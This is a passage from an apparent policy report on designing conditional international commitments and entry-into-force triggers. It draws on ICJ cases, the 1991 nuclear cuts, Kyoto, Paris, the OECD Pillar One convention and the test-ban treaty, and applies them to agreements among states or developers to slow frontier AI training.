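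In the *Frontier Dispute Case (Burkina Faso / Mali)* (1986), a five-judge chamber of the International Court of Justice found that Mali's declaration was not a binding promise. The outcome depended on Mali's intention, and the judges thought they should be especially cautious because the declaration was not directed to any particular recipient. They contrasted Mali's position with France's. In their view, France could bind itself only through unilateral statements, because it could hardly have accepted a negotiated settlement without weakening its claim that its nuclear tests were lawful. Mali and Burkina Faso could have used the normal method, "a formal agreement on the basis of reciprocity". The judges took the absence of such an agreement as evidence that Mali had not meant to create a legal duty.

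This reasoning is a problem for a government that wants to declare "we will if you will", because it is naming another party and asking for something in return. If the two governments can talk to each other, they can probably sign an agreement, and a judge will wonder why they didn't.

How serious the problem is depends on the kind of statement. After the Mali case, a court seems very unlikely to find a legal duty in a president's remark to reporters that the country will pause some activity if a rival does too. A formal declaration addressed to the rival would have a better chance of being binding, particularly if it stated that it created a legal obligation and specified what the rival had to do. It would also help if the text explained why the governments had not made an agreement. For instance, they might not recognise each other, or one might fear that negotiating would imply that its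 past conduct was unlawful.

The result changes again if the rival replies with a matching declaration. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty can consist of two or more related documents, whatever their title, and states can consent to it by exchanging them. If both declarations are in writing and show an intention to be bound, the two governments have probably made a treaty. They would then have the protections of treaty law, but negotiating a single text would have given them the same protections with clearer terms.

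Governments can also make a treaty without meaning to. In a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice held in 1994 that the signed minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never intended to make one.

The Mali decision has limits as a precedent. The president's remark was an extreme case, and the judges treated the possibility of a formal agreement as one circumstance bearing on his government's intention, without ruling that conditional declarations can never bind. The contrast they drew with France is also questionable. Australia had asked France for a written assurance, and settlement agreements commonly state that neither side admits fault, so France may have had more options than the judges supposed. Still, a drafter can't count on a later court to reason that way, so it is safer to put a conditional promise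 in a treaty unless there is a reason, preferably stated in the text, why that cannot be done.

### A century of reciprocal declarations

Conditional declarations clearly bind states in one area of law. Article 36 of the Statute, the treaty that set up the International Court of Justice, allows the court to hear certain legal disputes between states that have declared in advance that they accept its jurisdiction. Each acceptance applies only towards other states that have accepted the same obligation. Lawyers call this the optional clause because a state can belong to the court's system without making a declaration. A state that makes one can limit it to a period of time or make it conditional on reciprocity from several states or from particular ones.

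Brazil used this freedom under the court's predecessor in 1921, when it accepted compulsory jurisdiction on condition that at least two of the powers with permanent seats on the League of Nations Council did the same. This was a commitment with a participation threshold, made by a single state. It raised none of the doubts of the Mali case because the Statute had already set out the procedure for such declarations and their legal effect.

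The International Law Commission leaves these declarations outside its principles for the same reason, although it considers the court's reasoning about them fully applicable to ordinary unilateral declarations. The cases show how reciprocity works when two states write their promises separately, and the results surprised the losing governments.

France sued Norway in the *Norwegian Loans* case, decided in 1957, over bonds that Norwegian borrowers had sold to French investors, who wanted repayment at the value of gold. France's declaration excluded disputes that France itself considered essentially within its national jurisdiction. Norway's declaration had no such exception, but it included a condition of reciprocity. Norway argued that this allowed it to use France's exception and treat the dispute as domestic. The court agreed and dismissed the case because it had jurisdiction only where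 the two declarations overlapped.

A state that writes itself an escape clause under this system lets any state it might want to hold to account use the same clause. Suppose a government promises to halt large AI training runs, except those it considers necessary for national security, provided that its rival does the same. Under the reasoning in *Norwegian Loans*, the rival may exempt any run it considers necessary for its own security, so the promise would constrain neither side much. Judge Hersch Lauterpacht went further in a separate opinion, arguing that a state which decides for itself whether it has a duty has not accepted one, so France's whole declaration was invalid. The majority did not rule on this because neither government had raised it. France dropped the exception two years later.

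In 1984 the United States tried to extend reciprocity to withdrawal. It had promised in its 1946 declaration to give six months' notice before ending the declaration. On 6 April 1984 it announced that, with immediate effect, the declaration no longer covered disputes with Central American states. Nicaragua sued three days later over American support for armed rebels and the mining of its harbours. The United States argued that Nicaragua could have withdrawn at once because its declaration had no notice period, and that reciprocity gave the United States the same freedom.

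The court rejected the argument because reciprocity concerns the scope and substance of states' promises, including their exceptions, and not how the promises begin, how long they last or how they end. A state also can't use reciprocity to escape the terms of its own declaration. The court doubted that Nicaragua could have withdrawn immediately, since good faith required a reasonable period of notice even for a declaration that mentioned none, and three days was too short. A drafter who wants both sides to have the same notice period therefore has to write it into both promises.

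The two governments also disagreed about whether Nicaragua had joined at all. It had made its declaration in 1929 under the earlier court but apparently never completed the ratification needed to bring it into effect. The judges held by eleven votes to five that they had jurisdiction under the optional clause, relying partly on the fact that Nicaragua had for decades let others treat it as bound. Five judges dissented on whether a party had accepted "the same obligation", even though there were a Statute, a depositary and published lists to consult. Two governments that exchanged pledges only in speeches would have none of these to help them settle such a dispute.

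States can also exploit the timing of their declarations. In December 1955 Portugal deposited a declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction and sued India three days later. India, which had accepted jurisdiction years earlier, received no warning, but the court allowed the case to continue. Several states have since excluded claims from states that accepted jurisdiction only recently, and the United Kingdom requires twelve months between a state's acceptance and its claim.

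A little over 70 states now have declarations under the optional clause, but the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. France withdrew in January 1974, during the nuclear tests case, and the United States ended its declaration after losing the argument about jurisdiction in 1984. The clause is good evidence that a standing procedure can make conditional declarations legally effective, but it gives much less reason to think that powerful states will stay bound once a promise becomes burdensome.

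### The nuclear cuts of 1991

A political commitment avoids these legal questions. The largest test of this approach to arms control began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced in a televised address that the United States would cut its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. He called on the Soviet Union to take similar steps, and President Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later. By contrast, the two countries had taken about nine years to negotiate START, the treaty on long-range weapons they had signed that July.

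The United States promised to withdraw its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads from around the world and destroy them. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, take its bombers off alert and cancel several missile programmes. Gorbachev promised to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles. He would also remove similar weapons from ships and submarines, store or destroy air-defence warheads, and stop nuclear testing for a year. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed Gorbachev's promises in January 1992 and added others, including one to eliminate half of Russia's short-range nuclear weapons for aircraft.

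The American weapons were off the ships by the middle of 1992. By then Russia had also brought home the short-range weapons that the Soviet army had kept in the other republics, which had been one of Bush's main worries after the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. A treaty probably could not have done this so quickly, especially since the Soviet Union, which would have had to negotiate it, ceased to exist in December 1991.

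Nobody verified the cuts. The promises provided for no inspections or exchange of figures, and the two sides started without an agreed count of the weapons. Western estimates of the Soviet stockpile of short-range weapons in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to more than 20,000, so outsiders could not have calculated how many remained even if they had known how many Russia destroyed. In 2004 an American official said publicly that Russia did not appear to have met all of its commitments. Russia's foreign ministry replied that Russia had carried out nearly all of the measures, which it described as goodwill gestures rather than obligations.

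Russia had a reasonable legal case for saying so, although it wasn't certain to win. Bush and Gorbachev were heads of state who made specific promises in public, much as France's president had in 1974. But neither government treated the speeches as law, and this would count as evidence of what they had intended. Governments that want a promise to stay political can say so. When 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, they stated in the text that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty.

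Most of Bush's cuts did not depend on a Soviet response, so his initiative was not, strictly, a conditional commitment. Gorbachev, however, offered to eliminate all short-range naval weapons, and to withdraw nuclear bombs and missiles from front-line aircraft units, if the United States did the same. The United States did not accept, and it still keeps nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe. In this episode, only the unconditional steps drew a response. But this is a single case, and the conditional offers may have failed entirely because they concerned weapons that the American government wanted to keep.

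The incentives in 1991 were also unusually favourable. Many of the American weapons were in Germany, where reunification and the end of the Soviet alliance in eastern Europe had removed their purpose. Moscow had its own reasons to collect small nuclear weapons from republics that were about to become independent. Neither country would have been in much more danger than before if the other had secretly kept some nuclear artillery shells. In the two-developer game, by contrast, B gains most by racing while A slows down. A hidden AI training run could give its owner a lasting lead, so developers would have a much stronger incentive to break an unchecked promise than either country had in 1991.

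Political commitments are also easy to reverse. In 2018 the United States announced plans for a new nuclear cruise missile for its navy without having to withdraw from anything first. That same year it left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which it had described as a set of political commitments, by presidential announcement. This can be useful in a short arrangement that both sides expect to review. In 2025, for instance, Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too.

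### Comparing the forms

| | Treaty | Unilateral declaration | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What makes it binding** | Each state's consent, once the treaty is in force | A clear, specific public statement by someone with authority, showing an intention to be bound | Nothing in law; only reputation and the other side's likely response |
| **A condition that others join** | Drafters write it into the clause on entry into force | Possible, but it can suggest that the state was only making an offer, and doubts favour that state | Any wording is possible; in 1991 one side acted first and invited a response |
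| **Who can invoke it** | The other parties, and outsiders if the parties meant to give them rights | The states to which it is addressed, which may be all states | Any government can protest, but no court can enforce it |
| **Withdrawal** | As the treaty or the Vienna Convention allows | Not arbitrarily; terms, reliance and changed circumstances all matter | At any time, at a political cost |
| **Time needed** | Often years, or much less if signature is enough | Days | Days |

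Breach of a treaty or a unilateral declaration gives the injured state a legal right to complain, but a court can hear the complaint only if it has jurisdiction, for example through a disputes clause in the treaty or matching declarations under Article 36. Otherwise, the state has to rely on diplomacy or on stopping its own performance where the law permits this.

Some problems in a draft suggest that its author should have picked another form:

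- A unilateral declaration makes more sense with the words "in return" added. Its author wants a bargain, and should try to negotiate an agreement that binds both sides.
- The state that would have to act first can't tell from the declaration exactly what it must do to bring the other's duty into force. Restrictive interpretation then works against the party that has already taken the risk.
- A political commitment covers something that either side could profitably continue in secret. Legal form alone won't solve this, but a treaty can at least give inspectors a right of access.
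- One government calls the document an obligation in its press release and the other calls it a statement of goodwill. They should settle this before either acts on it, because afterwards each will have a reason to insist on its own version.
- A treaty needs approval from legislatures that are unlikely to vote before the danger it addresses has arrived. Consent by signature may be quicker where domestic law permits it, and if that is impossible, a political commitment could cover the first months while ratification continues.
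- Each side's exception depends on its own judgement, whichever form the document takes. Turning a promise of this kind into a treaty makes it look more serious without adding much that anyone could enforce.

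## Writing the trigger: who must join before the duty begins

Whatever legal form they choose, the parties have to state in the text whose consent starts the duty. Some treaties require the consent of every state involved, and others match states in pairs. Drafters have also set thresholds that combine the number of countries with their share of the problem, awarded points, or listed the required states by name. Several of these methods gave someone more power over the agreement than the drafters intended.

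### Every state in the war

Article 2 of *Hague Convention IV*, the 1907 treaty on land warfare, made its rules apply between the parties "only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention". These included rules on the treatment of prisoners and on what an occupying army may seize.

The convention had been in force since January 1910, but Article 2's condition had to be met in every war, for as long as the war lasted. A ratification count has to reach its target only once. If a single state that had never joined the convention entered the fighting, the rules stopped binding everyone else in that war.

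The clause existed because states fight in coalitions, and a government that accepted limits on its army did not want to face an alliance with a member that had accepted none.

The condition was unmet from the first day of the First World War, which began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia, a country that had not ratified the convention. The Dutch government, which keeps the treaty's records, does not list Serbia or Montenegro in its online register (Treaty Database, *Convention respecting the laws and customs of war on land*). The register shows signatures but no ratification for Bulgaria, Greece, Italy and Türkiye (then the Ottoman Empire), all of which later entered the war. Germany, Russia and Britain had ratified in November 1909, and France and Belgium in 1910, but on a strict reading the convention still did not apply between them.

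The older 1899 convention on the same subject, whose text is in the Legal Tools database, partly filled the gap. It applied in a war between two or more of its parties, and Serbia was a party. But its rules ceased to bind as soon as a state outside the convention joined either side, so each new entrant to the war again raised the question of whether they applied.

*The ICRC in the First World War* (2016) describes how the International Committee of the Red Cross dealt with such problems. The committee's journal published an interpretation in July 1917 and revised it six months later. The article also cites the historian Isabel Hull for the contrary view that the 1899 convention was in effect for the whole war. The 1906 Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers had a similar clause, and the American legation in Bern was still explaining its position under that clause in December 1918, a month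 after the armistice.

The clause was at most a minor cause of the war's atrocities, because armies also broke rules that their governments claimed to respect. But it let people argue for four years about whether the treaty was binding.

In 1929, governments dropped the clause that made the rules on wounded soldiers and prisoners binding only if every state in the war had joined. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 also left it out. Under Article 2 of the 1949 conventions, the parties stay bound to one another even if another state in the war has not joined, and they are bound towards that state if it accepts and applies the rules. Article 1 moves further from reciprocity by having states "undertake to respect and ensure respect" for the conventions in all circumstances. ILA Reporter, an Australian international law blog, calls this duty central to compliance.

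Dropping the condition was easier for these rules than it would be for many others. Each prisoner belongs to a particular army, so a government can treat French prisoners properly whether or not Serbia has signed, and it loses little military advantage by doing so. A state asked to give up a decisive weapon would have more reason to insist on the condition.

Hague Convention IV is still in force with Article 2 unchanged, and the Treaty Database lists no ratification for 13 of the states that signed it in 1907. Article 2 matters much less now because the Nuremberg tribunal held in 1946 that the convention's rules had become customary law by 1939, binding even states that had never joined. That ruling came decades after the convention was signed, and after a second world war, so drafters cannot count on custom to fix a bad trigger.

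### A ban that lapsed one enemy at a time

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Each state took on the duty when it ratified, and owed it only to other states that had ratified. A state that stayed out could not delay or cancel the ban between two states that had joined.

France, the Soviet Union, Britain and many other countries added a further condition by reservation: the protocol would stop binding them towards any enemy that broke it or whose allies broke it. In effect, they promised only not to use gas first. The wording about allies also extended the condition from pairs of countries to coalitions, because one country's use of gas could release its enemies from their duty to its partners.

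A condition of this kind protects only a state that can retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, after both countries had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, and Ethiopia had no gas. Iraq and Iran were both parties when Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian troops in the 1980s.

The major powers in Europe did not use gas against each other's armies in the Second World War, as the reservations would lead one to expect. But the United States, which had not ratified the protocol, did not use gas either. President Roosevelt promised in 1943 not to use it first and threatened to retaliate if the other side did. Fear of retaliation probably mattered more than the legal condition, which mainly formalized that threat.

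The protocol remains in force. France, Russia and Britain have withdrawn their reservations. The United States, which ratified in 1975, keeps one for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its parties to use chemical weapons under any circumstances, so the reservations now matter mostly in dealings with the few states outside the convention.

Commitments to cut emissions, halt nuclear tests or slow AI research need a threshold for the whole group, because a state can't keep them toward some treaty partners and not others. A ban on poison gas can apply to each partner separately, since an army can use gas against one enemy and withhold it from another.

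### Fifty-five countries and 55 percent

The Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialised countries, had a two-part trigger. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Neither a few large emitters nor many small ones could therefore bring the treaty into force by themselves.

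At first, no country could block the protocol alone. Even without the United States, which had the largest share at 36.1 percent, the others had 63.9 percent. After President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, Russia could block it alone. Russia had 17.4 percent, and without Russia and the United States, the remaining countries had 46.5 percent, which was too little for the protocol to start.

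A treaty's slack is the weight that can stay outside without preventing it from taking effect. With a threshold of 55 percent, the slack is 45 percent. Each refusal reduces the slack, and a country gains a veto once its share is larger than what is left.

| Countries that have refused | Slack left | Who can then block the treaty alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | Nobody |
| United States | 8.9 | Russia (17.4) |
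| United States and Australia (2.1) | 6.8 | Russia, Japan (8.5) and Germany (7.4) |

Russia's veto was therefore an unintended result of another country's decision. Japan nearly gained one too when Australia announced in June 2002 that it would not ratify, but Germany and Japan had just ratified.

The American refusal made Russia's consent more valuable to everyone else, but it also made Russia more reluctant to join. Russia's emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990, and its target only required it to stay at the 1990 level, so it expected to have spare allowances to sell. The United States would have been the obvious buyer, so its refusal left Russia with less to gain from joining.

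The other countries made concessions to get Russia to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. At the Marrakesh climate conference in November 2001, they raised the credit that Russia could claim for managing its forests from 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that this was bound to help Russia's position on Kyoto. Russia ratified the protocol in November 2004, and it entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

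Nobody can say how much of the trade deal was a concession to get Russia to join Kyoto, since the European Union had its own reasons for wanting the deal. The forest credit was more clearly a concession, and it did more harm to the treaty because it let Russia emit more. To bring the protocol into force, the other parties gave up some of the emission cuts it was supposed to deliver.

The requirement that 55 countries ratify caused much less trouble. Iceland became the fifty-fifth in May 2002, more than two years before Russia ratified. But a simple count can also be slow. A later amendment, which set new targets for 2013 to 2020, needed acceptance by three-quarters of the protocol's parties and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Kyoto is still in force, although it sets no emission limits for the current period.

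The Paris Agreement of 2015 used the same two numbers but counted the whole world's emissions. By the United Nations' figures, China had about 20.1 percent, the United States 17.9 percent and Russia 7.5 percent. Countries with up to 45 percent of emissions could again stay out without blocking the agreement, so China and the United States could not have stopped it by themselves. If Russia had refused too, only 54.5 percent would have remained, which was too little for the agreement to take effect. China and the United States joined in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force that November, less than eleven months after its adoption.

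Paris took effect quickly partly because the wider base gave no country a veto. Each country also chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it, so joining committed governments to far less than joining Kyoto would have committed the United States to. A treaty that attached the Paris trigger to a heavy duty would probably not take effect as quickly.

The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, but the agreement stays in force for its other parties. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force, unless its text provides for that. A drafter who wants the duty to lapse when a major party leaves therefore has to write a second condition, closer to the old Hague clause.

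Kyoto fixed each country's share of emissions at its 1990 value, which avoided arguments about whether the treaty had started because anyone could add up the published table. But the table gave Russia a share based on emissions from before its economy shrank. Newer figures would have been more accurate but easier to dispute. For a treaty that may wait seven years to begin, a fixed table still seems better, provided that the drafter checks whether newer figures would change which countries can block it.

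### Points for taxing multinationals

In October 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*. The convention would let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinational companies where their customers are, even if the companies have no office there. In return, countries would give up their digital services taxes, which fall mainly on large technology firms.

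According to the OECD's summary, *Multilateral Convention Amount A Pillar One Overview*, the trigger is ratification by 30 states that are home to at least 60 percent of the parent companies the rules would initially cover. An annex converts those percentages into points. The ratifying states need 600 points in total, and the United States has 486, according to OECD Pillars' *OECD releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention* (2023).

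OECD Pillars gives the total as 1,000 points, while other accounts give 999. Either way, the United States has a veto, because the rest of the world has at most 514 of the 600 points required. If the United States joined, it would bring 81 percent of the required points, far more than any other country could, and the other ratifying states would need only 114 between them.

Unlike Russia's veto, this one was in the text from the beginning. It also makes some sense, because without the United States the treaty would miss nearly half of the companies it was written for, and the other governments would have little to share. A threshold of 51 percent would technically have removed the veto, but the treaty could then have taken effect without the United States only if almost every other country with points had joined.

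If a treaty can't take effect until a particular government ratifies it, anyone who can stop that government from ratifying can also block the treaty. Ratification in the United States requires two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators could keep the convention from taking effect anywhere.

In this case, the negotiations ran into trouble before the points threshold could apply. Taylor Wessing's *OECD publishes Pillar One convention* reported that the convention was not open for signature when it was published, because Brazil, Colombia and India held different views on some items. According to International Tax Review's *Amount B reservations holding up pillar one agreement, OECD reveals*, a single member later objected to the convention over Amount B, a separate part of the package. If negotiators can adopt a text only by consensus, any one of them can block it, however carefully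 the threshold is designed.

EY's *Pillar One Update from Co-chairs of Inclusive Framework on BEPS* (2025) describes a statement of 13 January 2025 in which the chairs of the negotiations were still listing open issues. A week later President Trump issued a memorandum disowning the earlier American commitments. Digital Policy Alert's *US participation in OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A* records this as the end of American participation in the convention. Without the United States, the other countries cannot reach 600 points even if they all sign.

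Drafters could use one feature of the convention elsewhere. Once the threshold is reached, the duty starts only when the states that have ratified decide on a date for the convention to enter into force. This lets them see who has joined before they commit to a date. The drawback is that they must negotiate a second time, and a state that has become nervous can stall.

### Forty-four states by name

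The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, it enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and is still not in force 30 years later.

*Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg* (Koplow, 2017) explains how the negotiators arrived at this trigger. No government wanted to give up testing while a possible enemy remained free to test. Many delegations wanted the five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) to join from the start, and many also insisted on India, Israel and Pakistan.

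The negotiators also had the Chemical Weapons Convention as a warning. It needed ratification by any 65 states to take effect, and in 1996 it looked as if it might do so without the United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons.

A list of eight countries would have met these concerns, but India did not want to be singled out as a problem. Others objected that a special place in the text would reward countries for having acquired nuclear weapons. The negotiators therefore chose neutral criteria. They listed the states that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, had taken part in its 1996 session and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. Forty-four states met these criteria.

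The neutral description spared India and the others some embarrassment, but it gave 36 more states a veto. Even if each of the 44 states had independently had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would have been only 41 percent. At 95 percent each, it would have been about 10 percent. The real odds were worse because India's opposition was already public.

Koplow reports that the countries insisting on a broad list included China, Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt. Of these five, only Britain has a ratification in place today. Some may have had doubts about the treaty and felt safe supporting it because the trigger was unlikely to be met, much as a country that plans to stay out may still vote for a high threshold. Or they may have sincerely wanted, as they said, not to be bound before their rivals. Both motives lead to the same vote, so other negotiators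 could not easily tell which was at work.

The United States opposed the list but accepted it because the alternative might have been no treaty. It hoped that international pressure would eventually get everyone to join. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

In late 2026, nine of the 44 ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to be in the same position as the United States. It said it would remain a signatory and would not test unless the United States did.

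Russia's reversal reduced the number of ratifications from 36 to 35. A state that has waited 23 years for its rivals to join can withdraw its consent, though drafters tend to assume that ratifications will accumulate until they reach the threshold. The trigger was designed to protect Russia from being bound alone and had done so, but the government still treated its unequal position as a grievance.

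The treaty's defenders can point out that nuclear testing has nearly stopped anyway. By Koplow's account, only North Korea had tested in this century. But the treaty can't be the whole reason, since Russia's last test was in 1990, Britain's in 1991 and the United States' in 1992, before the negotiations had begun. France and China stopped in the months before the treaty opened for signature, so it is more likely to have influenced them. These pauses also remain voluntary.

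If the treaty has not entered into force after three years, Article XIV lets the states that have ratified it hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, but they cannot lower the threshold. They also cannot use the ordinary amendment procedure to change it, because that procedure does not operate until the treaty is in force.

To get round this, Koplow proposes that willing states negotiate a second treaty, an implementing agreement, that adopts most of the test ban's text and lets each state waive the 44-state condition for itself. The ban would then bind those states without waiting for the rest. The precedent is a 1994 agreement that substantially rewrote the deep-sea mining rules of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. Dozens of countries had ratified the convention by then, but it was not yet in force. Koplow still thinks ratification by all 44 states would be better.

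The 1994 agreement shows that states can do this, but it changed the mining rules to attract rich countries that objected to them. An implementing agreement for the test ban would instead go ahead without the countries that object.

Koplow notes that most countries already cannot legally test, because they promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The new agreement might therefore bind few governments that have a real choice. When Koplow wrote, it could have added a binding ban for Britain, France and Russia, but Russia has been an unlikely member since it withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023. The agreement could still give the remaining states a complete legal regime and a base for later members, but it would not resolve the original worry about rivals.

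### Choosing between a veto and a free rival

A demanding trigger protects signatories from being restrained while a rival stays free, but it also lets the rival keep the duty from starting for anyone by refusing to join. A lenient trigger starts the duty sooner, but the rival may carry on as before. Drafters can use the slack calculation to see when they can avoid this tradeoff.

Suppose the parties' weights add up to 100. One party has 30, and the others would feel safe under the duty only if no more than 20 stayed outside. The threshold must be at least 80 to protect them, but it can't exceed 70, their combined weight, without giving the large party a veto, so no threshold meets both conditions. If the others could accept 30 staying outside, a threshold of 70 would work.

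In general, a drafter can protect the signatories without giving a particular party a veto only if the others can bear that party's absence. If they can't, their dependence on that party gives it a veto, and changing the number in the trigger only hides that veto. Such dependence is likely in an agreement on frontier AI, where one or two countries matter far more than the rest. The drafter then has to make the absence easier to bear, by making the duty lighter or shorter or by adding a right to leave, or pay the party to join.

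The same calculation shows which vetoes serve no purpose. The test ban's signatories needed perhaps eight countries to join in order to feel safe, but the treaty gave 44 countries a veto. Finland and Peru did ratify, but requiring their ratification did little to improve the trigger.

| Treaty | What the trigger requires | Who could block it alone at the outset | Time until it started |
|---|---|---|---|
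| Paris Agreement | 55 parties and 55% of world emissions | Nobody | Under 11 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | Nobody | Just over 4 years |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties and 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions | Nobody | Just over 7 years |
| Pillar One convention | 30 states and 600 points | United States | Not started |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | Each of the 44 | Not started after 30 years |

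The three treaties that gave nobody a veto over their entry into force have all taken effect, while the two that allowed a veto have not. Five cases can't establish much, particularly since the duties differ so widely. A ban on nuclear testing, for example, might have stalled among the nuclear powers under any trigger. But the pattern is a reason to ask for a specific justification of each veto in a draft.

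A lenient trigger can also bring a rival in. In October 1996, Hungary became the sixty-fifth state to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, which meant the convention would take effect the following April. States that stayed out would face restrictions on trade in certain chemicals and could not help run the new inspection body. The United States and Russia owned the most chemical weapons. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect, and Russia ratified later that year. The convention was in force without Russia for about six months, though some had feared that both countries would stay out.

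Kyoto's start did not lead the United States to join. The country lost little by staying outside Kyoto, whereas staying outside the chemical weapons treaty would have hurt American chemical companies. A drafter who relies on an early start to attract a rival should be able to say what that rival loses once the treaty begins. Under the 1925 protocol and the test ban, a rival that stayed outside would have lost very little.

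Drafters can also vary what they count. The terms for an international study group on jute, reproduced in the United Nations handbook, required participants that together accounted for 60 percent of world trade in jute, with no minimum number of countries. Participants that had agreed only to apply the terms provisionally counted toward this share, and the European Community could join. Including provisional participants means the threshold can be met sooner, but those participants have made a weaker promise. Where a regional body can join alongside its own members, the text must also prevent the same trade from being counted twice.

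The waiver that Koplow wants to add to the test ban also attracted interest during the original negotiations, and an earlier treaty had already used one. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, was to take effect only once every country in the region had joined and several outside powers had accepted related protocols. But any state could waive these conditions for itself, and the treaty entered into force in 1969 among those that did. Brazil ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, but both kept the conditions until 1994, when Argentina also joined. Cuba was the last country in the region to ratify, in 2002.

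A waiver suits a group whose members have different fears, because willing members can begin while cautious ones consent without being bound before their rivals. This comes close to letting each party choose its own threshold, although Tlatelolco offered only two options. But the countries most worried about each other may be the last to waive. The treaty was in force among its willing members for 25 years while Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, remained outside its restrictions.

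The threshold could also fall after a fixed date, say from 80 percent to 65 percent after three years. This would have helped the test ban's supporters more than the conference their treaty provides for when entry into force is delayed. But a state that hopes to benefit from the others' restraint only has to wait for the lower threshold, and states that signed because of the higher one may want to withdraw their consent. The text should therefore let each signatory decide again when the threshold falls. The drafter can then count on fewer members when the treaty takes effect, but those members will have accepted the lower threshold.

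## Protecting those who commit first

A trigger depends on how many parties have consented, so somebody has to consent first. An early mover, a party that commits before it knows whether the others will, can lose out even if it has no obligations until they join.

| Cost of committing early | Example | Device that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Performing alone | A developer slows down while its rival races | No duty before the trigger, or laws that all start together |
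| Preparing for a duty that never starts | A government hires inspectors for a treaty that fails | Provisional application, or payment if the threshold fails |
| Revealing one's position | An employer learns who signed a pledge | Secrecy until enough people have signed |
| Losing bargaining power | Holdouts win concessions that early signatories never got | A modest duty now and a larger one if others match it |

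The cost of preparation can be enough to stop a deal. In the two-developer game, A lost nothing if B refused its offer. Suppose instead that A first has to spend 0.5 on rewriting contracts and hiring auditors, and wastes the money if B never joins. Slowing together is worth 2 more to A than racing, so A should go ahead only if it thinks B is at least 25 percent likely to join. If preparation costs 1.5, that threshold rises to 75 percent.

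### No duty before the trigger

Most treaties deal with the first disadvantage by making the main duty binding on no one until the trigger condition is met. Until then, those who commit early have only the duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country waiting for a treaty to take effect owes much less than compliance with it. In December 1993 the European Community put a 4.9 percent tariff on gearboxes from a General Motors factory in Austria, less than two weeks before an agreement ruling out such tariffs took effect. A Community court annulled the tariff in 1997, relying on the principle of good faith behind Article 18. The case was fairly easy because the Community had taken away the tariff-free treatment it was about to owe. A country that had signed a treaty to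 slow AI training could probably carry on at its usual pace while it waited, but it would have more trouble defending a huge training run timed to finish the day before the limits began.

A signatory can end this duty by making clear that it will not join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. For a state that has already consented, the duty lapses if entry into force is unduly delayed, but the convention doesn't define an undue delay.

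Under the nuclear test ban treaty, the states that committed more fully may, awkwardly, have the weaker duty. In 2016, twenty years after the treaty opened for signature, the five recognised nuclear powers jointly stated that a nuclear explosion would defeat its object and purpose. Yet Britain and France, which have ratified the treaty, could argue that the long delay in its entry into force has released them from Article 18. The United States and China can't use that argument because they have only signed.

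The bigger weakness is that a rival can use the waiting period to build whatever the treaty would limit. Drafters can reduce this risk by writing their own interim duty, such as a freeze on computing capacity at its level on the day of signature, that lapses on a set date. But a state that accepts the freeze before its main rival does is restraining itself alone, so the freeze also needs a small trigger of its own, such as acceptance by that rival.

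### Applying a treaty early

Article 25 lets states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or they otherwise agree. Inspectors and secretariats can start work during the wait, so less preparation is wasted.

According to the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), states that apply a treaty provisionally take on a binding obligation unless they agree otherwise, and a state that breaches it is responsible under international law. As with a treaty in force, a state can't use its domestic law to excuse a breach, although the states can agree in advance on limits based on domestic law. A state can normally stop applying the treaty by notifying the others that it doesn't intend to become a party, and the guide sets no general notice period.

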